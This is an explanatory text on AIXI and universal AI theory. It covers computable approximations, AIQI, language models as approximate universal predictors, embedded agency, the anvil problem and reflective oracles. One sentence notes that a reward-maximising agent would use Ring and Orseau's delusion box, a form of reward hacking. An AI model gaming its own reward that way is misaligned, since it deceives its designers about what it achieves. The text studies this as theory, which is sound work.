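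Hutter regards the separation of learning from calculation as one of his key insights, and he illustrates it with encryption. The RSA method encrypts messages with a public key that is the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who knows the primes can decrypt a message quickly, but finding them from their product takes far too long in practice. However, a program that finds the primes by trying every number is short, so AIXI would need very little experience to learn to decrypt messages, which makes breaking the code an easy problem in Hutter's theory.

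### Solving the unlimited problem first

In an article for Arbital, a website about AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), Yudkowsky (2015) compares AIXI to the perfect rolling sphere of physics. Real balls are dented and sometimes slip, but people must understand the perfect sphere before they can understand how real balls roll.

Arbital's *Mechanical Turk (example)* supports this approach with a historical case. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that a famous chess-playing automaton must have a person hidden inside, because each step of a calculating machine follows necessarily from the one before and chess moves do not. The automaton did hide a person, but Poe was wrong that a machine could not play chess. In 1950 Shannon described how a program could play perfectly by searching every line of play, and in 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov. Shannon's perfect program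 was useless in practice, but he understood what work a chess machine had to do, which Poe had not. The article concludes that people who cannot solve a problem even with infinite computing power are confused about the problem itself.

A problem with no solution on an unlimited computer has none on a limited one either, since the unlimited computer could run the same program. Researchers still do not have to find the unlimited solution first, because engineers can build a system that works before anybody understands why, as they did with language models.

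Assuming unlimited computation is more convincing as a way of finding the cause of a failure. An agent that maximises reward would use Ring and Orseau's delusion box even with unlimited computing power. A faster computer would not fix this, so designers have to look for the fault in the goal.

### Starting from the limits

In the 1950s Herbert Simon argued that people make decisions with limited time, knowledge and ability to calculate, and he called this *bounded rationality*. On this view, coping with such limits is a large part of intelligence. Wang included scarce resources in his definition of intelligence for this reason, and Chollet likewise made efficiency central to his.

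Chess also supports this side. Genewein and colleagues note that simply giving a brute-force search more computing power fails on virtually every problem beyond toy examples, including chess. Progress came from making the search more efficient, for instance with learned estimates of how good a position is.

Theorists have also put the limits into the mathematics. In 2013 Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun published a theory that treats deliberation as a cost. The agent starts with default probabilities p₀ for its actions, and pays more the further it moves away from them. Its best choice is then to take each action a with a probability proportional to

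p₀(a) · e^(β·U(a)),

where U(a) is the action's expected utility and β measures how cheap deliberation is. In the Two Coins Game with fair coins, suppose the default is to make each guess a third of the time. With β = 0 the player keeps to the default and wins 33 cents per round on average. With β = 4 the player guesses 1 in 58% of rounds and wins 39 cents. As β grows, the player approaches the perfect policy and its 50 cents. Perfect rationality is thus one extreme of the theory, in which thinking costs nothing.

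Limits on computation also undermine some of the guarantees for AIXI. Solomonoff's bound assumes that the true environment is among the predictor's hypotheses. A limited agent can consider only environments that it has enough computation to simulate, and the real world is almost certainly not one of them. Fast algorithms with good guarantees exist for environments with few distinct situations, but just 20 objects that can each be in 10 states produce 10²⁰ situations, which is too many for an agent to list.

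Hutter raises the possibility that no efficient agent can be derived from a short definition. His example is the number Ω, the probability that a program chosen by coin tosses eventually stops. The first n binary digits of Ω are enough to work out which programs of up to n bits stop, but no algorithm can compute all its digits. Hutter speculates that evolution, through an enormous amount of trial and error, may have stored similarly compact and hard-to-compute information in our genes. If human reasoning depends on such information, AIXI's equation leaves out the important part.

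### Why no program can compute AIXI

AIXI's equation requires the total weight of all programs that print exactly the percepts in a given history. If running a program shows that it prints a wrong percept, AIXI can discard it. But if the program has printed nothing for a billion steps, it may still print the right percept, or it may run forever without printing anything more.

Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can settle this kind of question for every program. If a program H could always determine whether a program eventually stops, we could write a program D that runs H on D's own code, then runs forever if H predicts that D will stop, and stops otherwise. H would be wrong about D, so no such H can exist.

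A computer can still approximate the weights from below. It runs more and more programs for longer and longer, and adds a program's weight to the total whenever the program prints the required percepts. The total never falls and approaches the true value, but nobody can tell how much is still missing. Suppose the next percept is either a reward or no reward, and the totals after a million steps are 0.30 and 0.20. The estimated probability of a reward is then 60%. If a slow 3-bit program finally prints "no reward", it adds 0.125 to the second total and the estimate falls to 48%, which may change the best action.

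Hutter described AIXI as "only asymptotically computable". He meant that an algorithm could produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action, although nobody would know when it had settled. Theorists call anything with such an algorithm *limit computable*. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that AIXI in general is not even limit computable. One difficulty is that actions can tie. If pressing L and pressing R are equally good, the algorithm may keep switching which one it estimates to be slightly better, so its guesses may alternate forever.

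The remedy is to accept any action whose value is within a small amount ε of the best. The algorithm can then keep its current choice until another action looks clearly better, so its choice eventually stops changing. *On the Computability of AIXI* shows that this version of AIXI is limit computable even with an infinite horizon. Leike argues that any ideal of a perfect agent should be limit computable, since an ordinary computer cannot approximate anything beyond that level. He also constructed a limit-computable agent based on BayesExp, a variant of AIXI with added exploration.

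Planning is a separate obstacle that an agent would face even if it were given the universal prior. Planning is computable, but the number of possible futures grows exponentially with the horizon. With two actions and four possible percepts, there are 8 possibilities per step, about a billion futures over 10 steps and about 10¹⁸ over 20.

### AIXItl

Hutter's own computable version of AIXI limits programs to a length of l bits and a running time of t per step. He first considered limiting the programs in AIXI's prior this way, which represent possible environments. The resulting agent would outperform any chess program that searches by brute force within time t, but it would take about 2ˡ times as long. Hutter called it practically useless, because a brute-force program plays chess very poorly in a reasonable amount of time.

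His agent *AIXItl* instead runs candidate policies, each of which is a program. At each step, every program recommends an action and estimates its total future reward, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. If one program recommends L with an estimate of 5 and another recommends R with an estimate of 8, AIXItl presses R.

A bad program could win this contest by promising an enormous reward. AIXItl therefore admits only programs for which there is a mathematical proof that they never overstate their expected reward, as measured by the universal prior. The procedure is:

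1. Generate every string of a chosen length and check whether it is a valid proof that some program never overstates its reward.
2. Keep the programs that have such a proof and are no longer than l bits.
3. At each step, run all of them for time t. Treat any program that has not finished as promising zero.
4. Take the action recommended by the program that promises the most.
5. Receive the next percept and return to step 3.

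Suitable programs exist because a computer can approximate AIXI's value from below. A program can run part of this approximation, stop, and report the reward it has established so far, a figure that may be too low but is never too high.

Hutter proved that AIXItl's guaranteed reward is always at least as high as that of any other program within the same limits whose guarantee has a short enough proof. He therefore calls AIXItl "effectively more intelligent" than any other agent with these limits on time and length. However, the theorem compares the rewards that programs can prove, not those they actually obtain. A program that drives excellently but cannot prove a good lower bound on its future reward would rank below a mediocre driver that can. Hutter acknowledges this gap, and also a problem that arises when the top-ranked program changes from step to step. Each program must then be able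 to continue plans begun by others, which may be difficult.

Each step takes time of order t·2ˡ. If l is only 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ candidates. A computer that ran a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years for one action, and each additional bit would double that time. Searching for the proofs beforehand would take longer still. AIXItl shows that if some program of modest size can act intelligently and justify its actions, a systematic search will find one at least as good by this standard, but it doesn't provide a quick way to find one.

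### A version that plays small games

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) presented the first approximation of AIXI that an ordinary computer could run. The approximation uses faster methods in place of AIXI's two impractical parts, weighing all programs and searching through all futures.

Their agent makes predictions using *context tree weighting*, an algorithm from data compression. It predicts each bit of the next percept from the bits just before it, including those that encode the agent's actions. One hypothesis might be that only the last bit matters, and another that the last three matter. If a 1 has followed a particular context 8 times out of 9, the estimated probability of another 1 in that context is (8 + ½)/(9 + 1) = 85%.

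At each point in the tree of possible contexts, the algorithm averages two options, stopping there or looking one bit further back, so the agent doesn't have to choose how far back to look. This averaging is equivalent to a mixture of all possible trees that gives simpler ones more weight, as the universal prior does. There are already 458,330 trees that look back at most five bits, but the time to update the mixture grows only in proportion to the maximum depth.

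The agent plans with *Monte Carlo tree search*. It generates a few hundred possible futures at random from its own predictions, instead of considering every one. It more often tries actions that have done well in these simulations, but also returns to those it has rarely tried. In one game, the agent moved around a 4 × 4 grid and planned 12 steps ahead. A full search would have covered about 69 billion futures, but the agent used 500 simulations per move while learning.

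The agent started each game without knowing the rules and had to learn them from experience. In a game called Tiger, for example, there is a tiger behind one door and a pot of gold behind another. Opening the tiger's door loses 100 points, and finding the gold earns 10. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the door with the gold 85% of the time. After listening once, opening the indicated door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average. If listening again indicates the same door, the probability that it hides the gold rises to 97%, and opening it is worth about 6.7 points on average.

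Veness and colleagues report how much experience and planning time the agent needed to play nearly perfectly:

| Game | Steps of experience | Planning time per action |
|---|---|---|
| Maze with a piece of cheese | 2,500 | 0.5 s |
| Rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent | 10,000 | 2.5 s |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 0.3 s |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 10.6 s |
| Noughts and crosses against a random opponent | 500,000 | 4.1 s |
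| Kuhn poker (a three-card version of poker) | 5,000,000 | 0.1 s |

Veness and colleagues found that the agent matched or outperformed two rival general-purpose learning algorithms on every game where they compared them. But the games were a weak test of planning. When they replaced the tree search with a much simpler planner, most scores hardly changed. The exception was an extended version of Tiger, in which the agent has to listen while seated and then stand up before it can open a door. The agent's average reward in that game fell from 3.97 to −0.97.

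The hardest test was a version of Pac-Man in which the agent saw only its immediate surroundings. It learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, which makes them vulnerable.

These results showed that AIXI could inspire a working algorithm, but two compromises separate that algorithm from AIXI. One is that it considers only a restricted set of hypotheses. Suppose a sequence has a 1 at positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0 everywhere else. A very short program can print it, but the gaps between the 1s keep growing. A predictor that looks back at most 96 bits will eventually see only zeros before each 1, so it can never learn the pattern. Veness and colleagues also thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to handle real images or sound.

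The other compromise is in how the agent explores. AIXI explores whenever the information is worth the reward it gives up to get it, but working this out requires planning far ahead. The practical agent planned only 2 to 12 steps ahead in these games, so Veness and colleagues made it take random actions while it was learning.

### Predicting returns instead of the world

AIXI and its approximations are *model-based*, meaning they predict what the environment will do and use the predictions to plan. Many practical learning algorithms are *model-free* and learn directly which actions lead to high reward. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, published in February 2026, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee introduced AIQI, the first model-free agent with a proof of near-optimal behaviour in general environments.

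AIQI predicts its *return*, the discounted reward over the next H steps, for each action it could take now. Like AIXI, it weighs many hypotheses and updates them with Bayes' rule, but its hypotheses are about returns rather than percepts. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted return, and occasionally a random one. AIQI can calculate an action's return only after H steps, so it uses several predictors in rotation, each of which records a return only at widely spaced steps.

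An agent can learn to act well over many steps without planning. Suppose that button A gives a reward of 0.6, while button B gives no reward but leads to a second room where one of two buttons gives a reward of 1. At first, the agent chooses at random in the second room, so B has an average return of about 0.5 and A looks better. The agent still presses B at random occasionally, and so learns which button in the second room gives the reward. As it begins to choose that button, the return from B rises towards 1, and the agent learns to predict more reward from B than from A and switches to B.

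Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings, AIQI's value will with probability 1 eventually stay within any chosen margin of the best value still achievable. This guarantee is close to strong asymptotic optimality, which AIXI lacks. Like strong asymptotic optimality, it does not rule out irreversible mistakes.

The proof also requires AIQI's hypotheses to include the correct probabilities of its own returns. Those probabilities depend on AIQI's behaviour, which depends on its hypotheses, so the requirement is circular. Theorists can satisfy it with a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may use the device. AIQI in its general form is therefore as theoretical as AIXI.

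AIQI can also do worse than AIXI when it learns from somebody else's actions. If the history comes from a person who always chooses at random in the second room, AIQI will predict a return of 0.5 for B and prefer A. AIXI would learn what each button does and work out that it could do better than the person. Kim and Lee use a longer version of this situation to prove that AIQI, unlike AIXI, can fail to learn a good policy from a history even when another agent could learn one from it.

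Kim and Lee also built a practical version of AIQI with context tree weighting, and compared it with the agent of Veness and colleagues on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. Over eight runs of each game, AIQI earned more reward for the same computing time because it did not have to simulate possible futures. This is modest evidence, because the games are tiny and Kim and Lee reduced the older agent's simulations on the grid from 500 to 40 to keep the running time manageable. They note that the older agent can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computing power.

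### Language models as approximations of AIXI

Genewein and colleagues argue that developers of language models may already be approximating part of AIXI. Their argument starts from the training method, in which a model gives a probability to each possible next word or symbol and is penalised by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that came next.

Suppose someone trains a network this way on many series of coin tosses, each from a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After 8 heads in 10 tosses, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (8 + 1)/(10 + 2) = 75% for another head. This prediction has the lowest average penalty, so a network that learns to minimise the penalty will make it, even though nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it. In 2024 Grau-Moya and colleagues extended this idea to sequences generated by random programs, for which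 the ideal prediction is Solomonoff's. On this view, pretraining a large model on internet text approximates universal prediction with limited resources, and the approximation improves with scale.

The step from coins to internet text is less secure, because internet text is not a random sample of all computable sequences. The ideal predictor for it therefore has a different prior from Solomonoff's, and Solomonoff's guarantees do not automatically apply.

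Genewein and colleagues say that turning a predictor into an agent by the AIXI recipe would also require developers to add explicit planning and decision-making, including computing time for search when the model is in use. They leave open how far the software that turns language models into agents already does this, or whether models learn to plan implicitly when developers train them further with rewards. Catt and colleagues had shown in 2023 that prediction can in principle replace much of this planning. Their agent, Self-AIXI, predicts its own future actions as well as the environment, and uses these predictions to estimate the value of each action without searching for the best plan. AIQI also does without a model of the environment.

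A language model's training data raise the same difficulty as AIQI's second room, because most of the text records what others did. Genewein and colleagues note that watching others is not always enough to learn to make decisions. A model may accurately predict what a typical person would do next, but not what would happen if the model did something better.

They also warn against comparing AIXI directly with a trained chatbot. AIXI is a learning algorithm that starts with no data, so a chatbot would easily beat it in a first conversation in English. A fair comparison would either give AIXI the chatbot's training data or start both from nothing and add up their rewards over a lifetime. Even then, a specialised algorithm may do better on a particular set of benchmarks. AIXI's advantage is guaranteed only as the range of tasks approaches all computable environments.

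Genewein and colleagues call their arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". They list continual learning, very long inputs and robust planning as weaknesses of current models, and they do not rule out a fundamental flaw in the present approach. They concede that Universal AI theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI, and compare it to thermodynamics, which gives the limits on engines but not a way to build them. They think somebody may build superintelligence before theorists connect the ideal to practice.

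## The separation between agent and environment

A faster computer could bring an approximation closer to AIXI, but another idealisation would remain, because AIXI is not part of the world in which it acts. When a policy π interacts with an environment μ, the probability of a history of actions a and percepts e is

π(a₁) · μ(e₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁e₁) · μ(e₂ | a₁e₁a₂) · …

The model assigns every factor to either the agent or the environment. The environment determines what the agent perceives, but it cannot change the agent's policy, π. The agent affects the environment only through its actions. AIXI also relies on this separation when it plans, because its equation takes a maximum at every future step. As Yudkowsky notes, AIXI assumes that its future selves will keep updating their beliefs and maximising reward in the same way.

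Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, pictures a barrier between agent and environment with two slits, one for sensory information and one for the agent's outputs. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), compare AIXI to Alexei, who plays a video game and affects it only through the controller. They contrast him with Emmy, an *embedded agent*, who is part of the world she is trying to change. Emmy has no clearly defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Theorists call agents like Alexei *dualistic* or Cartesian, after Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances.

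### What AIXI's hypotheses leave out

AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is incomputable, since no program can work out its beliefs exactly. An environment that contains AIXI is therefore not among its hypotheses.

Limiting the computation does not solve the problem. Soares imagines a predictor that considers all programs up to a certain length that run for at most t steps per turn. The predictor has to run all these programs, so it needs more than t steps per turn, and so does any program that simulates a world containing it. The predictor therefore assigns zero probability to its own existence. Raising t does not help, because the predictor's running time rises too.

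Demski and Garrabrant object not only that the real world might be incomputable, but also that the known optimality results for AIXI's actions assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. Nobody knows how well AIXI would act if the true environment were missing. A universal predictor, by contrast, does almost as well as any computable predictor even in that case.

The separation also limits what AIXI can believe about its own hardware. A program in its prior can describe a computer in great detail, but not as the source of AIXI's actions, because the program receives those actions as input. The program can therefore predict that rewards will stop or that actions will no longer have any effect, but not that AIXI will choose differently because something has damaged its computer or rewritten its code.

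A similar problem arises when AIXI agents interact with each other. If two of them play rock-paper-scissors, each one's environment contains the other, and neither has such an environment among its hypotheses. The theorem that AIXI's predictions converge to the truth therefore does not apply, and the two may never learn to predict each other.

### An anvil above the computer

Critics often illustrate the difficulty with an agent that drops an anvil on its own computer. Suppose that an approximation of AIXI controls a robot, and an anvil hangs above the computer that runs the approximation. The robot earns 0.5 per step for ordinary work and has 100 steps left. If it pulls a rope, it earns 1 at that step, and the anvil crushes the computer. Two programs fit everything the agent has seen so far:

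| Program | Total for working | Total for pulling the rope |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless: work continues afterwards | 50 | 50.5 |
| Fatal: all rewards stop afterwards | 50 | 1 |

If the fatal program has probability q, pulling the rope is worth 50.5 − 49.5q, so the agent pulls it if q is below about 1%. The fatal program is longer because it needs code for the exception. The agent leaves the rope alone if that program is 6 bits longer, which makes q 1/65, or 1.5%, but pulls it if the program is 7 bits longer, which makes q 1/129, or 0.8%.

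AIXI could therefore avoid the anvil without any concept of its own destruction, if experience gave enough weight to the program that predicts the anvil will end its percepts. It cannot learn this by trial, and it has received more percepts after everything it has dropped so far. Watching anvils crush other computers would teach it what anvils do, but it would also need a hypothesis that connects one particular computer with its own rewards. For example, a program could simulate the room and copy AIXI's percepts from that computer's memory. Once the anvil had destroyed the memory, the program would have nothing to copy, and AIXI treats the end of its percepts as the end of reward. Nothing guarantees that such programs would outweigh, in time, those that predict the anvil is harmless.

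The essay *The Problem with AIXI* considers giving AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, a scanner that reports the state of each of its transistors, so the agent can learn how its hardware relates to its computations. The essay argues that a Cartesian agent with an accurate model of its hardware would still not recognise what severe damage means. This claim is too strong for damage that ends all rewards, which AIXI can represent. It is more convincing for damage that changes the agent's choices.

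In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) gives an example, credited to Samuel Alexander, of an environment damaging an agent's computer. A robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer, making it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. It would remember its earlier bad actions, but only as poor choices. More visits would not correct the mistake, because AIXI plans its future actions rather than predicting them.

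Hutter doubts that dualism is a serious problem in practice. He argues that people long believed in immaterial souls and mostly managed fine. However, people also feel pain, and those who cannot feel it often injure themselves badly. Designers could imitate pain by lowering the reward whenever sensors detect damage, but they would have to anticipate which kinds of damage matter.

Wyeth and Hutter also devised a fix, which Wyeth calls *hardened AIXI*. At each step, the agent ignores the record of its past actions and uses its percepts to recalculate which actions it would have chosen. For example, a magnet held near the processor might make the robot turn left when the agent's calculation favoured right. Ordinary AIXI records left as its own choice, whereas hardened AIXI recalculates its choice as right and treats the left turn as an event in the world, which its hypotheses can explain. Wyeth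 proved that hardened AIXI earns exactly as much reward as an undamaged AIXI would in an environment that included the interference.

With this change, the agent could learn about the anvil from experience. After harmless tampering, it would give more weight to programs in which physical contact with the processor disrupts the robot, and simple programs of this kind would probably predict that a heavy blow disrupts it permanently. But engineers would have to tamper with the processor before the robot could reach the rope, and the computer would already have to approximate AIXI very well. Wyeth could not establish whether such an agent would also understand the benefits of upgrading its computer.

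### When the reward depends on how the agent thinks

Some situations do not fit the framework at all. In Soares's Heating Up game, an agent faces a box with ten prizes. Action P takes one prize. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but working out how to do X requires an enormous calculation. The box contains a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot.

Soares points out that no environment in Legg and Hutter's measure represents this game, because the reward depends on what the agent calculates as well as on what it does. Suppose one agent finds X in a look-up table and another calculates it. Under the theory, they have the same policy, but the first gets ten prizes and the second gets none.

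Wyeth considers the example weak because an approximation of AIXI that controls its own calculations would learn which of them produce heat, and one that does not control them could still learn to predict the heat. This is a good answer to the worry that a real agent would be helpless. It treats the choice of calculations as an action, which redraws the boundary around a smaller part of the machine. Legg and Hutter's measure still cannot distinguish two agents with the same policy.

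### Why removing the boundary is difficult

Letting the agent reason about itself as part of the world would remove the separation, but it makes a choice harder to define. AIXI evaluates an action by giving it to each program as input. An embedded agent's action is a fact about the world, which the agent may be able to work out in advance. If the agent is certain that it will take a $5 note, it assigns probability zero to taking a $10 note instead, and calculating the expected reward given that it takes the $10 requires dividing by zero.

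Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can choose $5 over $10 through logic alone. The agent knows its own program, which takes the $10 unless it finds a proof that the $5 is better. If it found a proof of the statement "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing," it would take the $5. The statement would then be true, because the agent wouldn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a proof of a statement would make it true, then the statement has a proof. An agent that searches for long enough therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

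Changing the order in which the agent searches for proofs can avoid this result, but Demski and Garrabrant note that misleading proofs can be short too. Adding a little uncertainty is also not enough, because an agent that is almost sure it will turn left may imagine turning right only as the result of damage to its circuits, and so expect turning right to go badly.

### Predicting actions and percepts together

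In *AIXI Agent foundations*, a sequence of posts on the forum LessWrong, Cole Wyeth argues that theorists should state AIXI's supposed limits rigorously and study them within the theory. He expects that many of these limits can be repaired within the theory and that others do not arise in practice. Wyeth (2025) could find no solid formal proof that AIXI cannot work as an embedded agent, so he and Hutter investigated the claim in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

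*Joint AIXI* applies the universal prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts. The programs in the prior must therefore account for the agent's actions as well as its percepts, so the agent's own behaviour becomes evidence about the world. However, no program in the prior is powerful enough to generate joint AIXI's actions.

Wyeth and Hutter test the idea in about the simplest environment possible, where action 1 earns 1 and action 0 earns 0. They prove that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never settles on this rule. The product of the probabilities it gives to the correct rewards shrinks to zero, while for ordinary AIXI the product always stays above a fixed positive number.

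This failure has been proved only for the case where an adversary picks an incomputable sequence of actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever act that way. Wyeth and Hutter partly repair it by removing the semimeasure loss, which means rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1 at each step. They prove that the predictor then learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. They think the result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open.

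### Reflective oracles

Another repair enlarges the set of hypotheses until it includes agents as powerful as the one making the predictions. Game theorists had already studied this problem. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer analysed players of a repeated game who learn about one another by Bayes' rule. They proved that play approaches a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone, if each player's prior contains a "grain of truth". This means the prior gives positive probability to what the other players actually do.

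The condition is hard to satisfy. Suppose Anna and Ben each have a list of strategies that the other might use. Anna's best strategy, given her list, may be missing from Ben's. If Ben adds it, his beliefs change, and his new best strategy may be missing from Anna's list. The players cannot solve the problem by simulating each other either, because each simulation would contain another, without end.

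An *oracle* is a hypothetical device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. An oracle usually cannot answer questions about machines that use that same oracle, but a *reflective oracle* can. It answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this machine outputs 1 greater than q?" It must answer yes if the probability is above q and no if the probability is below q, but may answer at random if the two are equal.

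The oracle's random answers avoid contradictions. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than ½, and then does the opposite. It would output 0 after a definite yes and 1 after a definite no, so either answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random. Players of rock-paper-scissors avoid a similar paradox by choosing each move a third of the time.

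Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benja Fallenstein applied this idea to AIXI in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). Their agent, which others call *reflective AIXI*, considers all environments that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. They proved that such a program can also compute the agent's own policy. Its hypotheses therefore include environments containing other such agents, so each agent has a grain of truth about the others. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to solve the problem for all computable games that unfold move by move, whether or not the players know the rules.

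The 2025 paper also uses reflective oracles to give an example that was missing from the theory of Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions. *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, by Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, had assumed that Self-AIXI's policy was among the policies the agent considered possible, but gave no example in which this was true.

Reflective AIXI is easier to approximate than AIXI is known to be, because some reflective oracles are limit computable. Wyeth and Hutter consider it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. But the agent still needs unlimited computation, so it knows every consequence of its beliefs, and it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself. There are also many reflective oracles, and theorists have not agreed on a reason to prefer one.

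### An agent that doubts itself

In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth combines a reflective oracle with the joint prediction of actions and percepts. His *self-reflective AIXI* chooses only its current action and predicts its later actions from experience. It could therefore learn that it misbehaves in radioactive rooms, and avoid them.

An agent that predicts its own future actions may trust itself too little. Suppose it is on an island, where staying is worth 0.5. It could jump into the sea and swim to a better island, worth 1, but once in the water it could also let itself sink, which is worth 0. It swims very well, so it should jump and swim. But if it thinks it is less than 50% likely to choose to swim once in the water, it will stay on the first island and never find out that it would have swum. AIXI does not have this problem, because it assumes it will carry out its plans.

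Wyeth published a proof that an agent with enough trust in itself acts almost optimally. He has since marked the proof as broken and doubts that the theorem is true as stated. He has also concluded that the theory of AIXI cannot directly address limited computation, because an agent with AIXI's resources would never need a calculator or a notepad.

### Universes that contain the agent

Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, mostly at Google, developed a fuller theory in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, published in November 2025. Their agent's hypotheses are *universes*, which give probabilities for the agent's own actions as well as for its percepts. Let w be the weight of a universe λ, and ρ the agent's overall prediction, averaged over all universes. After a history h, the agent updates the weights once for its action a and again for the percept e:

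w(λ | h a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

w(λ | h a e) = w(λ | h a) · λ(e | h a) / ρ(e | h a)

AIXI does not treat its own actions as evidence about the world. An agent that does can learn from its choice of action, especially about other agents that resemble it.

To choose an action, the agent considers what it would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. Philosophers call this *evidential decision theory*. *Causal decision theory*, by contrast, considers only what the action would bring about. The two can disagree when an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Suppose that the agent's rewards are:

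| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 5 | 1 |

If the agent treats the copy's choice as independent of its own, defecting is better whatever the copy does. Suppose instead the agent gives probability s to universes in which the copy always makes the same choice as the agent, and otherwise expects the copy to cooperate half the time. Cooperating is then worth 3s + 1.5(1 − s), and defecting is worth s + 3(1 − s). The agent cooperates if s is above 3/7, or about 43%.

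A causal decision theorist would object that cooperating does not cause the copy to cooperate. The mathematics does not settle this dispute. Meulemans and colleagues adopt evidential reasoning partly because it allows this kind of cooperation, and partly because it suits current AI models, which also predict actions and observations together.

If an agent gives positive weight to the true universe, including itself, its predictions about the world and its own actions provably converge to the truth with probability 1. When several such agents interact, each one's policy eventually becomes almost the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. Those beliefs about similarity may be wrong, and the agents must meet further conditions to reach an equilibrium based on the true similarities.

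Meulemans and colleagues also prove that suitable sets of universes exist. They construct one with reflective oracles and another with the *Reflective Universal Inductor*, a new universal predictor that can make predictions about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. They show that the universal prior gives more weight to universes with similar agents, because these have shorter descriptions. If an agent takes 100 bits to describe, two unrelated agents take about 200 bits, but two copies take only slightly more than 100.

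How far the agent treats itself as part of the world depends on how it plans. One version plans all its future actions and, like AIXI, ignores its predictions of what it will actually do, so it could make AIXI's mistake in the radioactive rooms. Another version chooses only its next action and uses its model of itself to predict the actions after that, so it could learn to stay out of the rooms.

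### Scoring an agent that is part of its world

Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI can define intelligence only by being much bigger than the world it has to learn about. This is true of AIXI but not of Legg and Hutter's score, which can also measure how well a small program does in environments far more complex than itself. The score requires only that the environment affect the agent through its percepts alone.

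Some embedded agents meet this requirement. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) models an agent as a small machine inside a simulated universe. One such universe is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The machine is always smaller than the universe, but Lewandowski and colleagues prove that if the rest of the universe affects it only through its inputs, the machine and the rest of the universe are equivalent to an ordinary agent and environment. The separation can therefore accurately describe part of a physical world. It fails if something reaches the machine by another route, as an anvil or radiation would.

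Assuming that the agent is separate from its environment does little harm when grading a chess program, because somebody else keeps the computer cool, powered and safe. The score is less useful if success depends on the agent protecting its own hardware or managing its own calculations. In the Heating Up game, the score is undefined, so the assumption restricts the definition of intelligence as well as the model.

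In 2012 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed a definition of intelligence that does not separate the agent from its environment. In the definition's most extreme form, the agent is a collection of bits inside the universe's computation, and its score depends on what happens after somebody places it there. This definition would distinguish the two agents in the Heating Up game. Demski and Garrabrant object that it relies on a kind of superintelligent designer who selects the agent from outside the universe. Wyeth and Hutter think it makes so few assumptions that it may not be a useful theory of intelligence.

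The assumption is a more serious problem for AIXI as a model of real agents, which can break down, meet copies of themselves and change their own programs. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter and Wyeth, use AIXI as the endpoint of a scale of intelligence, and a clear boundary may be a reasonable simplification for that purpose. But they also discuss AI that repeatedly improves itself as one route to superintelligence, and AIXI cannot model that process because its policy never changes.
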